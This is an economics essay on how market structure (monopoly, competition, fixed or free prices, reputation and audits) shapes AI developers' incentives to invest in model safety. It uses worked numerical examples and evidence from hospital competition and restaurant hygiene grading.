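In Mussa and Rosen's general model, the buyers who value quality most get the same quality as under competition but lose the most from monopoly, because they pay much more for it. Nearly everyone else gets lower quality, and the monopolist may price out the buyers who value quality least. In the example, it would stop serving students if there were twice as many clinics as students.

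AI products do come in tiers, but the model fits some kinds of safety better than others. It works well for per-use safeguards such as monitoring, but less well for safety that comes from training, which every customer can have at no further cost. If extra steps cost nothing in the example, the monopolist would give students and clinics the same version. (With enough clinics it would drop the students, but it still wouldn't sell them a worse model.)

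Advertising is a closer match. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to a monopolist that offers AI subscriptions with and without advertisements. It uses ChatGPT as an example. When OpenAI introduced advertisements, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages. Advertisements can make an assistant less useful if sponsors influence its recommendations, which OpenAI says does not happen in ChatGPT, or if users withhold information because they worry about how the company will use it. In the model, advertising makes the middle plans worse, which lets the monopolist charge more for an ad-free plan that has not improved. Some people on the cheapest plan gain, however, because advertising pays for a service they would otherwise not get. Privacy and freedom from commercial influence are among the easiest protections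 for developers to reserve for customers who pay more.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer restricts a model to protect the public or to charge selected customers more. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how developers in April 2026 sold some models to everyone, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept more capable ones, such as Claude Mythos Preview, for selected users. The paper argues that a developer can earn extra profit from a model for as long as it keeps access restricted. But restricting a powerful model may also prevent misuse, in which case the models on general sale are the less dangerous ones.

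### Money, time and reputation

Some people expect a monopolist to be safer than this analysis implies, for reasons that Vipra and Korinek (2023) set out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush releases, whereas a single responsible developer would give society time to understand and regulate AI. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many, and a concentrated industry may take more account of the risks it creates.

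A monopolist usually has more money to spend on safety, but neither condition for maximum profit contains *F* or the size of the profit, so a gift of $1 billion would not change the most profitable price or level of safety. In the earlier example, the monopolist whose model fails once every 41 tasks could match the other's rate of one failure every 500. It would have to raise its price from $8.16 to $10, its sales would fall by 30 per cent, and its profit before one-off costs would fall by 14 per cent. It could easily afford this, but a profit-seeking owner has no reason to give up that profit. Spare money does help a developer that has found a profitable safety measure but cannot borrow to pay for it.

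Vipra and Korinek warn that a monopolist may spend its profits on faster progress towards more powerful models rather than on safety, and that those models could do more damage if they fail. They add that companies have less incentive to invest in quality when customers cannot easily move to a competitor. Their case for monopoly depends on the developer being "responsible", but market power does not give a developer a motive to invest in safety.

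The argument about time is stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A monopolist has no competitors, and many of its customers will keep paying for the old model while they wait. Suppose a new model would add $100 million a month to its profit. A three-month delay would cost $300 million, which is less than it would cost if customers could leave for a rival. The monopolist will still release the model on schedule unless it expects the testing to save at least $300 million in lost sales, legal claims and other costs.

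Reputation also gives a monopolist an incentive to invest in safety. An accident that makes people wary of AI in general hurts every seller. If it reduces the industry's profits by $1 billion, each of five equal sellers loses $200 million, while a monopolist loses the full $1 billion. A monopolist also finds it harder to escape blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is difficult to trace to its source. With only one seller, anyone who knows that an AI model caused the harm also knows whose model it was.

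The monopolist's safety elasticity already includes the incentive to protect its reputation if it covers a long enough period, so adding that incentive separately would count it twice. The incentive is limited to what the developer can lose. If an accident would cost the monopolist $1 billion in profit and cost everyone else $20 billion, reputation gives the monopolist a reason to spend up to $1 billion on prevention. Customers who depend on the model and have no alternative may keep buying after the accident, which would reduce the monopolist's loss and weaken the incentive.

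### Adding a motive

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, examined what a monopolist would do if it cared about more than profit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In their model, a company has the only AI that can replace certain human skills. It values its profit, the welfare of the wider population and the stability of the labour market. Its best price follows a modified Lerner rule:

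(price − cost of one more unit)/price = *M*/*e_p*

Here *M* summarises the company's motives. It is 1 for a company that cares only about profit and 0 for one that sells at cost. A company that would give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy has an *M* of one half, provided it does not care who gets the value or whose job is affected.

They calculated from American data on 525 occupations that a profit-maximiser would at first charge about 32 per cent above cost, and the company with an *M* of one half about 15 per cent. A company that balances profit only against labour-market disruption would instead start with a price above the profit-maximising one, because a high price slows the spread of AI and gives workers time to adjust.

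Lehr and Restrepo leave catastrophic risks aside, and their company chooses a price rather than a level of safety. But the same concern for buyers can also apply to safety. A company with an *M* of one half gives equal weight to the marginal and the average buyer, so it adds safety until the cost of a further step equals the midpoint of their valuations of that step.

When the monopolist with a $10 price and a safety elasticity of 0.2 also cares about its buyers, it lowers the price to $6.67, and its margin falls from half the price to a quarter. At the new price, the marginal buyer would pay about 13 cents for another step and the average buyer about 27 cents. The midpoint, 20 cents, equals the cost of a step, so the company keeps the model at 500 tasks per failure while serving more than twice as many buyers. Safety stays the same because the lower price brings in buyers who value it less,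 and with constant elasticities this exactly offsets the extra weight on the average buyer.

When safety is a one-off cost, the same motive can lead a company to provide more of it. In Gaynor's example with 8 million potential buyers, a company with an *M* of one half would provide about 10.7 steps instead of 8 and sell to 5.3 million people instead of 4 million. It provides more safety because each improvement reaches more customers and because it gives more weight to what the improvement is worth to them.

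A company may also value safety for its own sake, as some non-profit hospitals value the quality of their care. Gaynor shows that such a hospital behaves like a profit-seeking one that can produce quality more cheaply. If the monopolist with the $10 price doubled its safety to 1,000 tasks per failure and raised its price to $12, its profit before one-off costs would fall by only about 4 per cent. Small changes near the most profitable level of safety have little effect on profit, so even a mild preference for safety can change a monopolist's choice considerably. A mild dislike of safety work can do the same, since halving safety would reduce this monopolist's profit by only about 3 per cent.

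## How competition changes the choice of safety

A monopolist's dissatisfied customers can only keep paying or go without AI. Under competition, they can also switch to a rival, so a developer gains more from making its model safer but also loses more from making it more expensive. Competition can therefore raise or lower safety.

### When buyers can see the difference

Suppose many developers can supply equally good models at the same costs as in the monopoly example: $4 a unit before safety, and 20 cents a unit for each step of 100 more tasks per serious failure. Under perfect competition nobody can charge more than cost for long, so the going price of a model with *z* steps of safety is

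*p* = *c* + *dz*

Each level of safety has its own price. A model that fails once in 100 tasks sells for $4.20, one that fails once in 500 for $5.00, and one that fails once in 1,000 for $6.00. Buyers who know the failure rates choose safer models as long as each additional 20-cent step in safety is worth at least that much to them. A student might choose the $4.20 model and a hospital the $6.00 one.

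If hospitals would pay $7 for a model with ten safety steps and nobody sells one, a developer can offer it at $6.50 and earn 50 cents a unit until competitors copy it and push the price down to $6.00. A developer that cuts its model to eight steps but still charges $6.00 loses its customers, because rivals sell eight-step models for $5.60.

Competition also ends the monopolist's neglect of committed customers that Spence described. Every buyer in this market chooses a level of safety, so the high value the hospital places on safety affects the safety developers offer, even though the hospital would never give up AI.

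The result depends on buyers knowing the failure rates, and on safety costing money each time the model is used rather than once. Companies that host open-weight models come fairly close to meeting these conditions for some safeguards. A host can let customers choose between the same model with and without a filter that screens requests, and charge more for the filtered version.

### When buyers don't notice or don't care

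Suppose buyers can see prices but not failure rates. A developer selling five steps of safety for $5.00 can remove one, cut its price to $4.90, and take customers from everyone else while still earning 10 cents a unit. The others have to follow or lose their sales. These cuts continue until safety reaches either a legal minimum or the point below which the model would fail so often that buyers could see it was useless.

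The outcome is the same when buyers know the failure rates but don't care about them, though these buyers lose nothing they wanted. The uninformed hospital misses out on ten steps it would have paid $6.00 for, because nobody can sell them to a customer who can't tell ten steps from one.

When buyers can't see safety, a monopolist can still afford to provide it if its owners want to, but a perfectly competitive developer can't. If the price elasticity of demand is 2 and other costs are $4 per unit, spending another $1 per unit on safety that buyers don't notice would reduce the monopolist's profit before one-off costs by a fifth. A perfectly competitive developer that did the same would lose $1 on every unit and soon go out of business.

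Many buyers notice large differences in safety but not small ones. Schmitt (2025) models a market with such buyers in *Competition With Limited Attention to Quality Differences*. Suppose hospitals can't tell a model with 500 tasks per failure from one with 450. A developer can then cut safety from 500 to 450 unnoticed, and once its rivals have done the same, the next cut starts from 450. Buyers could lose a lot of safety this way if they only compare the models on sale with one another. If they held every model to a fixed standard, such as 1,000 tasks per failure, safety would stop falling at that level.

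### Rivals raise both elasticities

Most developers have some rivals and some profit margin. If each takes the others' prices and safety as given, the Dorfman–Steiner condition still applies, and each spends a share *e_z*/*e_p* of its revenue on safety. Rivals raise both elasticities, because customers who would have put up with a high price or a poor safety record can switch to another developer. The effect on safety depends on how much each elasticity rises.

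The monopolist with a price elasticity of 2 and a safety elasticity of 0.2 might face rivals that raise its price elasticity to 10. The table shows the result for three possible values of its new safety elasticity.

| | Monopoly: *e_p* = 2, *e_z* = 0.2 | Rivals: *e_p* = 10, *e_z* = 0.2 | Rivals: *e_p* = 10, *e_z* = 1.0 | Rivals: *e_p* = 10, *e_z* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 (2.5*c*) | $4.55 (1.14*c*) | $5.00 (1.25*c*) | $5.56 (1.39*c*) |
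| Safety as a share of revenue | 10% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Safety spending per unit | $1.00 (0.25*c*) | $0.09 (0.023*c*) | $0.50 (0.125*c*) | $1.00 (0.25*c*) |
| Tasks per serious failure | 500 | 45 | 250 | 500 |

If buyers become readier to switch over price but not over safety, the model fails eleven times as often as the monopolist's. If both elasticities rise fivefold, the developer still spends a tenth of its revenue on safety, but the price has halved, so it spends half as much per unit. The safety elasticity has to rise ninefold before the model is as safe as it was under monopoly. Combining the conditions for price and safety shows why:

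*dz* = *c* × *e_z*/(*e_p* − 1 − *e_z*)

To keep spending per unit the same, *e_z* must rise in proportion to *e_p* − 1, which has gone from 1 to 9.

(A price elasticity of 10 is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for hosts of the same open-weight model was about 1.1, but a profit-seeking host that really faced that figure would charge eleven times its costs. Buyers probably respond more strongly over a longer period.)

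These falls in safety depend on the assumption that each elasticity is the same at every price. At 500 tasks per failure, a safety elasticity of 0.2 means that marginal buyers would pay 20 cents for another step at the monopolist's price of $10, and only about 2 cents at the competitive price. But a wrong dose costs a hospital just as much after a second developer enters the market, so it is not obvious why the hospital would value the step 90% less.

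If buyers instead value the step at a fixed 20 cents, the safety elasticity at the competitive price is (0.20 × 5/5.56) × 10 = 1.8, the value needed to restore 500 tasks per failure. Both the monopolist and the competitive developer add per-use safety until a step costs what buyers would pay for it, so market structure makes no difference. The same is true in the standard logit model, because the factor 1 − *s* multiplies the responses to both price and safety. A fixed sum seems more realistic for buyers who lose money when a model fails.

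Gaudin works out more generally when the number of sellers leaves quality unchanged. All buyers must value an improvement equally, and what Gaudin calls the quality parameter must equal one. When a developer slightly raises its price or lowers its quality, some of the customers it loses give up the product altogether, and the rest go to rivals. The quality parameter is the share of lost customers who give up the product after the price rise, divided by the share who do so after the fall in quality.

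Suppose 20 per cent of the customers lost over price give up AI. If 40 per cent of those lost over safety also give it up, the parameter is 0.5, and competing developers stop adding safety when a further improvement across the whole industry would still be worth twice its cost. If only 10 per cent of those lost over safety give it up, the parameter is 2, and competition makes models safer than a monopolist would.

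A low value is plausible for AI, because one developer's accident can make people less willing to use its rivals' models as well. Safety work then benefits competitors who have not paid for it. Gaudin describes this spillover as an externality in the version of the paper published in 2026. In an example from the earlier version, there are two sellers, and higher quality from either one also raises what buyers would pay for the other's product. If that increase is half as large as the increase for the seller's own product, a monopolist supplies 50 per cent more quality than the two competitors for the same total sales.

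Competition can also change who the marginal buyers are, because lower prices bring in new customers. When the quality parameter is one, only this effect matters, so competition raises quality if the new customers value it more than existing customers do and lowers it if they value it less.

### One-off costs need margins

Under perfect competition, developers cannot recover one-time spending on safety. If the price equals the cost of serving one more unit, nothing is left to cover the cost of a testing programme or of training the model.

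Competition also leaves each developer with fewer sales over which to spread a one-off cost. Suppose buyers purchase 500 million units a year, a testing programme costs $30 million, and every buyer would pay 20 cents a unit more for a tested model. The programme costs a monopolist 6 cents a unit. With three equal sellers, it costs each of them 18 cents a unit, which is still worth paying. With ten, it costs each of them 60 cents, so none will run it if each keeps its usual customers. In Gaudin's condition for the choice of quality, the one-off cost of a further improvement is likewise multiplied by the number of sellers and divided by total sales.

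However, a market with ten sellers is unlikely to keep all ten. One of them could run the tests, charge 10 cents more, and attract the other nine's customers, who would get an improvement worth 20 cents for half that. If it won the whole market, it would earn an extra $50 million from the higher price alone, against a cost of $30 million. Its rivals would have to test their models too, but the market can't support ten developers that all do so. Some would leave or merge, and the survivors would have enough sales and margin to cover the cost. When safety requires a large one-off expense, the market therefore tends to end up with a few sellers that charge more than the cost of serving a unit.

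If the models are otherwise identical, the market may not support even two such developers. The first to run the programme can charge 20 cents above cost, sell to everyone and make $70 million after paying for the tests. If the second runs it too, they undercut each other until the price reaches cost, and each loses $30 million. Differences in writing style or coding ability make this less likely, because they let several developers keep a margin, some of which they can spend on safety.

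Developers could also share the cost, for instance by jointly paying one organisation to build the tests. Hosts of open-weight models already benefit in a similar way, because the original developer paid for whatever safety training the model received. When competition keeps the hosts' prices close to the cost of computing, they could hardly fund that training themselves. The original developer needs income from another source to keep providing it.

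### Fixed prices and free prices

If developers couldn't compete on price, they would compete harder on safety. Suppose a regulator fixes the price at $10, which is what the monopolist would charge anyway. Each developer still adds safety until the margin on the extra sales equals the extra cost, which gives

*dz* = (*p* − *c* − *dz*) × *e_z*

At the fixed price, a developer facing a safety elasticity of 0.2 spends $1 a unit on safety, as the monopolist did. If rivals raise the elasticity to 1.0, it spends $3 and its model completes 1,500 tasks per failure. When developers could set their own prices, an elasticity of 1.0 led to a price of $5 and 250 tasks per failure. Buyers pay twice as much under the fixed price, and the model fails one-sixth as often.

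Gaynor and Town (2012), in *Competition in Health Care Markets*, set out this theory for hospitals, whose prices governments often fix. Quality rises with the number of hospitals and with the regulated price. It can rise too far, because hospitals may spend heavily just to take patients from one another. But Gaynor and Town point out that health improvements can justify a large expense. At the usual estimate of $100,000 for a year of life, giving 1,000 patients one more year each would be worth up to $100 million.

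The effect reverses when the fixed price is below the cost of serving a customer. Better care then attracts patients on whom the hospital loses money, and the more readily patients respond to quality, the stronger the hospital's incentive to deter them with worse care. AI subscriptions can create a similar problem, because a heavy user on a flat monthly plan may cost more to serve than the plan brings in. A developer gains nothing from a safeguard that mainly attracts more such users.

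Letting developers set their own prices can weaken their incentive to invest in safety in two ways. First, if buyers find prices easier to compare than failure rates, competition raises the price elasticity by more than the safety elasticity (see the table of elasticities). Second, rivals may respond to a safer product by cutting their prices. Kamien and Vincent, and separately Ma and Burgess, analysed markets in which sellers choose quality first and then compete on price.

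Suppose two developers each sell 50 million units at a margin of $1, and every 10-cent price difference moves 5 million units to the developer with the lower price. Either developer can make a one-off safety improvement for $12 million that every buyer values at 30 cents a unit.

If prices are fixed, the developer that makes the improvement wins 15 million units from its rival and earns another $15 million, so the improvement is profitable. The rival then has to match it or stay $15 million worse off, so both developers make the improvement.

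If both developers can change their prices, the rival's best response is to cut its price by 10 cents. The safer developer can raise its own by 10 cents and sell 55 million units at a margin of $1.10. It earns $60.5 million instead of $50 million, but the $10.5 million gain is less than the improvement's $12 million cost. The rival faces the same calculation, so neither makes the improvement, even though improving both products would cost $24 million in total and be worth $30 million to customers.

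Per-use safety is less vulnerable to this problem. If the improvement cost 20 cents on every unit instead, the safer developer would have a net advantage of 10 cents. Its rival's price cut would take away part of the benefit but couldn't turn it into a loss. The price cut also requires the rival to know about the improvement, and in Gaudin's model it disappears when sellers can't observe one another's quality before setting prices.

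Because of these two effects, competition can in theory either raise or lower quality when firms set their own prices. The same is true in Gaynor and Town's model of hospitals that negotiate prices with insurers, but there competition raises quality if patients ignore price because their insurance pays. Employees who choose between AI tools at their company's expense are in a similar position, as long as the company doesn't compare what the tools cost.

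### Four predictions

The next table compares monopoly with perfect competition when prices are free to adjust. "Elastic" and "inelastic" describe how strongly each seller's sales respond to safety. Each cell gives a prediction and an assumption that, if false, would overturn it.

| | Monopoly | Perfect competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Elastic demand for safety** | Substantial investment, equal to *e_z*/*e_p* of revenue. This assumes that buyers do not respond far more strongly to price. | Every level of safety whose cost buyers will cover. This assumes that safety costs money per use; a price equal to the cost of one more unit cannot repay one-off work. |
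| **Inelastic demand for safety** | Little investment. This assumes that the owners want only profit; owners who value safety can pay for it out of the margin. | The legal or technical minimum. This assumes that safety work has no other benefit; buyers may still pay for it if it also makes the model visibly more reliable. |

If buyers don't respond to safety, competition reduces it only if the monopolist would have given up some profit to make its product safer. When demand is elastic, competition improves safety most if the monopolist was neglecting committed customers who wanted more safety than its marginal buyers did.

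### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals can be used to test the fixed-price theory because Medicare and the English National Health Service (NHS) set the prices they pay. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. A good hospital attracts patients and so increases its own market share, which makes it hard to tell whether competition affects quality or the reverse. Kessler and McClellan therefore predicted each hospital's share from factors such as travel distance. They found that patients in more concentrated markets were significantly more likely to die within a year. Gaynor and Town note that the analysis left out the price Medicare paid, which can exaggerate the effect of competition.

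Gaynor and Town list ten studies of hospitals with fixed prices. Seven found better quality where there was more competition, one found worse quality, one found no effect and one had mixed results. All four English studies found better quality, but only three of the six American ones did.

Heart attacks are an odd choice for such tests, since the ambulance usually goes to the nearest hospital. Gaynor and Town argue that a hospital chooses a general level of effort to attract patients who do have a choice, such as those having planned operations, and that heart-attack patients benefit as well. The benefits of safety training can spread in the same way. If a developer makes its model more reliable to win hospitals as customers, students who use the same model benefit too.

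Colla and colleagues tested the theory on patients with very different degrees of choice. They used Medicare records from 2010 and 2011 for 1,376 hospitals and measured competition with the logit index, predicting it from driving times to guard against the same reverse causation. Heart-attack patients have little choice but are profitable. Hip and knee replacements are also profitable, and patients plan them weeks ahead, so competition should affect these most. Patients with advanced dementia have little choice and often stay a long time for a fixed payment, so hospitals may lose money on them.

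The results for heart attacks gave the theory some support. In a simple comparison, a hospital that faced much more competition (two standard deviations, or 0.32 on the index) had a 30-day death rate 0.67 percentage points lower, against an average of 14.8 per cent. When the analysis used the predicted index and adjusted for other differences between hospitals, the effect shrank to about 0.3 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Treatment after discharge did improve with competition, as the share of patients taking statins was 4.2 points higher, against an average of 75.9 per cent.

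The prediction failed for joint replacements. Colla and colleagues found no relationship between competition and the complication rate after hip replacements, which was 9.7 per cent. Only one of their six estimates for knee replacements showed a statistically significant improvement, and it was barely significant. That estimate implied a complication rate 0.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 8.8 per cent.

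For dementia, the test was how often hospitals gave dying patients a feeding tube, which specialists regard as a sign of poor care. The average was 6.2 per cent. Hospitals that faced much more competition used the tubes more often, by 1.4 points in the full comparison and by 0.7 points with predicted competition, the latter only marginally significant. This fits the theory that hospitals neglect patients they lose money on. (One sentence in the paper's introduction says the opposite, that care was worse in concentrated markets, but all six estimates in the tables agree with its abstract.)

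Colla and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a hospital's death rate for heart attacks and its complication rate for joint replacements. This is evidence against a general level of effort that benefits every patient.

Patients' lack of information may explain the result for joint replacements. The public could look up death rates for heart attacks but not complication rates for new hips and knees. Many patients also follow their doctor's recommendation, and doctors tend to refer patients to the hospital they are affiliated with even when its quality is low. If patients don't respond to quality, the safety elasticity is low however many hospitals they can choose from. However, the study compares hospitals at a single point in time, so lasting differences between them could have hidden an effect.

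England has tried hospital competition both with and without fixed prices. In the NHS internal market of the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies and family doctors who bought care for patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in 2008 that competition in those years raised death rates from heart attacks and shortened waiting times. Buyers could see waiting times, but death rates were not public, so hospitals seem to have shortened waits at the expense of quality that buyers couldn't see.

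In 2006 the government let patients in England choose their hospital, gave them information on quality and waiting times, and replaced negotiated prices with centrally set ones. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper) used this reform to estimate the effect of competition by comparing 2003/04 with 2007/08. Death rates, both from heart attacks and overall, improved more where hospitals had more competitors. The average Herfindahl–Hirschman index barely changed, from 5,561 in 2004 to 5,461 in 2007 on a scale where 10,000 means a single hospital, so the benefit probably came from letting patients choose among the hospitals they already had. Another English study listed by Gaynor and Town found that hospitals with more competitors were better managed.

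The reform changed prices and information at the same time, so the two English episodes can't show whether fixed prices made the difference. Competition also does not always reduce quality when prices are free to vary. *Do Higher-Priced Hospitals Deliver Higher-Quality Care?* examines the American private market, where hospitals and insurers negotiate prices. It finds that patients at more expensive hospitals were less likely to die where hospitals had enough competition, but that higher prices brought no detectable improvement in concentrated markets.

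AI developers set their own prices. Their customers can compare those prices in minutes but may need months of use to learn how often each model fails. In both respects, AI developers are more like English hospitals in the 1990s than English hospitals after 2006.

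## Perceived risk, audits and reputation

Customers can reward only the safety they perceive, and they perceive AI safety poorly. Serious failures are rare, and developers run most of the published tests themselves. New versions often replace a model before any one customer has used it enough to judge its safety.

### How long a buyer needs

Suppose a buyer wants to find out whether a model fails seriously once in 10,000 uses or once in 20,000. A clean record over the first 10,000 uses is weak evidence, because the worse model would have one 37 per cent of the time and the better model 61 per cent of the time.

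The buyer needs about 340,000 uses to identify either model correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Over that many uses, the worse model fails 34 times on average and the better one 17 times, so the buyer can classify a model as the worse one if it fails 25 or more times. By chance, the better model fails 25 or more times about 4 per cent of the time, and the worse one fails fewer than 25 times slightly less than 5 per cent of the time.

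A hospital with a million uses a year would reach 340,000 uses in four months, while a student with a thousand uses a year would need 340 years. If both failure rates were ten times lower, both buyers would need ten times as long. They would also have to recognise every failure. A wrong dose, for example, is not counted if nobody connects it with the patient's decline. By the time the hospital has its answer, the developer may have released another model.

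A developer that handles 10 million uses a day passes 340,000 in under an hour, so it can know much more about its product's safety than any customer, provided it can spot the failures. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compared AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly. Buyers who can't assess a product's risk can't adjust what they are willing to pay to reflect it. The paper adds that a company with inaccurate information about its own product's safety won't provide as much safety as its customers want.

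### How good models drop out

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) argued, with the example of used cars, that good products can be driven off the market altogether when buyers can't see quality. Suppose two developers have the same costs as in the earlier examples. The careful one sells a model with ten steps of safety, or 1,000 tasks per serious failure, which costs $6.00 a unit to supply. The careless one sells a model with one step, which costs $4.20. Hospitals would pay up to $7.00 for the safer model and $4.50 for the other.

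Hospitals can't tell the models apart and know only that half the models on sale are safe, so they will pay no more than the average of the two models' values to them, $5.75. At that price the careful developer loses 25 cents a unit, so it withdraws. Hospitals then realise that the remaining model must be the unsafe one and offer at most $4.50, which the careless developer accepts. If hospitals could have identified the safer model, they would have bought it at a price between its $6.00 cost and the $7.00 it was worth to them.

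If hospitals were more optimistic and believed that at least 60 per cent of models were safe, they would pay $6.00 or more, and both developers would stay in business for a while. But at $6.00 the careless developer earns $1.80 a unit and the careful one earns nothing, so the careful one has an incentive to become careless too. Jin and Leslie apply the same reasoning to restaurant kitchens in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Restaurants have no reason to invest in good hygiene that diners can't see, although diners may still eat out because inspectors enforce a minimum standard and restaurants have reputations.

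### A margin worth protecting

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would keep a promise of quality that no court could enforce. Suppose buyers find out after a year whether a developer delivered the safety it promised, and they tell everyone. A developer that cheats then loses all its future sales at the higher price buyers pay for promised safety.

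Let *g* be the amount it saves on each unit by cheating and *r* the yearly interest rate. The developer gains *g* per unit once. It gives up the margin in every later year, and that stream of income is worth (*p* − *c* − *dz*)/*r* today. Cheating therefore does not pay if

*p* − *c* − *dz* ≥ *r* × *g*

A developer that promises ten steps of safety and delivers one saves $1.80 a unit. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, it needs a margin of at least 18 cents a unit to stay honest, so the price must be at least $6.18. At the perfectly competitive price of $6.00 it has no future profit to lose, so it will cheat, and buyers who understand this won't pay for the promise. Klein and Leffler find an early version of the idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn high wages because customers trust them with precious metal.

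Discovery may take much longer than a year. If *f* is the chance in any year that buyers find out, the condition becomes

*p* − *c* − *dz* ≥ *r* × *g*/*f*

| Chance of discovery each year | Margin needed | Price of the ten-step model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.18 | $6.18 |
| 50% | $0.36 | $6.36 |
| 18% | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 10% | $1.80 | $7.80 |

Hospitals would pay no more than $7.00, so reputation cannot support the safer model if the chance of discovery is much below 18 per cent. Klein and Leffler likewise note that the premium must be higher when buyers share information badly or when new buyers who have not heard about past failures keep arriving.

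Shapiro argues in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that the premium also repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation. Shapiro's earlier paper, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), argues that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

Buyers must also be able to tell whether a price includes enough margin to keep the seller honest, which requires knowing the seller's costs, as Rasmusen and Perri point out. AI buyers mostly don't know these costs, so they can't tell whether a model is expensive because its developer earns a lot on each request or because it uses a lot of computing power.

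### Rivals who compete the premium away

Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that competition for market share may eliminate the premium. Suppose several developers each sell 100 million units at $6.18 and earn $18 million a year. One of them cuts its price to $6.05 for a year. Buyers have as much reason to trust it as before, because the margin on its future sales keeps it honest and it will charge $6.18 again next year. Some buyers therefore switch to it.

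If the cut permanently wins 10 million units, the developer earns $5.5 million this year instead of $18 million. From next year it earns an extra $1.8 million a year, which is worth $18 million today, so the cut leaves it $5.5 million better off overall. Its rivals can do the same calculation, so they can't all keep charging $6.18, and at lower prices none of them can credibly promise ten steps of safety.

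This happens only if the new customers stay long enough to make up for the price cut and the cut does not make the developer's sales more erratic. A developer has the most to gain from cheating during a burst of demand that it doesn't expect to last. In Kranton's formula, the margin needed is *r* × *g* times the ratio of the firm's highest possible sales to its average sales. If a popular release can briefly double a developer's sales, the margin needed rises from 18 cents to 36.

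Two kinds of customers could strain AI developers' reputations. Hospitals that build a model into their operations tend to stay with it, so an AI developer has reason to win them with a temporary discount. Software developers who try every new release create bursts of demand. A monopolist doesn't face a price war and usually has a much larger profit margin to lose, but fewer of its customers will leave when they discover that it has cheated.

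Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations existed partly to solve this problem. German butchers' guilds banned worm-eaten meat in sausages, and guilds also limited competition by restricting entry and working hours. Modern evidence is sparse. Kranton cites one study in which advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services, and another in which more profitable American airlines had better safety records. The airline result is a correlation, and good management could explain both the profits and the safety.

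### When one failure hurts every seller

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers know which firm made a bad product. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell, the whole industry loses future sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss.

Some people think AI safety has this problem even when everyone knows whose model failed. If a model can't do a job, a rival can easily show that its own model can, and the client switches. But rivals struggle to prove that their models are less likely to delete a client's records, because such failures are rare, so a client who suffers one may lose confidence in AI generally. A client can also try another model after a failed task, but not after a catastrophe. On this view, developers have a reason to share safety research but not capability research, although they also invest too little in safety research because some of the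 benefit goes to rivals.

One objection is that developers use safety research mainly to decide which requests a model should refuse. On this view, getting refusals right wins sales like any other ability, because customers can see at once when one model refuses and another helps. One reply is that this description of safety research is out of date. The disagreement is largely about which kind of safety is at issue, since some kinds are much harder for customers to observe than refusals. It takes the hospital months, for example, to detect the difference between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 20,000.

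The prediction about sharing also depends on what buyers can see about safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) expects developers to keep safety advances to themselves if safety helps them win customers. If so, better public information about safety would strengthen each developer's incentive to invest but might make it less willing to share advances with rivals.

All branches of a restaurant chain benefit from its reputation, and a lapse at one branch damages that reputation for the others. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, but franchised branches, which have separate owners, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Companies that host the same open-weight model are in a similar position if customers blame the model for a failure that one host caused.

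### Restaurant grades as a test of audits

An audit can make buyers' beliefs follow the facts more closely. If buyers care about safety but can't see it, raising the elasticity of their beliefs from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the safety elasticity five times as large. An audit can also support reputation by making discovery more likely. If the yearly chance of discovery rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the price needed to keep the developer honest falls from $7.80 to $6.36, and hospitals would still gain from the arrangement if the audit cost up to 64 cents a unit.

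The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County. Inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but diners rarely learned the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities adopted it at different times.

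Jin and Leslie combined inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before letter grades for hygiene were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. The policy also raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Diners probably cared about hygiene all along, and the grades let them act on it.

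Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses and found that the grades had reduced them by 20 per cent. Many cities cited this result when they considered introducing grades.

The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of reported illnesses. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading and found the same apparent effect. When they used a fuller statistical model, the estimated effect in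 Los Angeles disappeared. They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that admissions did fall in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why admissions began to fall years before the grades existed.

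The evidence that customers respond to grades is therefore much stronger than the evidence that grades prevent illness. Without the hospital result, it is also harder to rule out that inspectors were lenient. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

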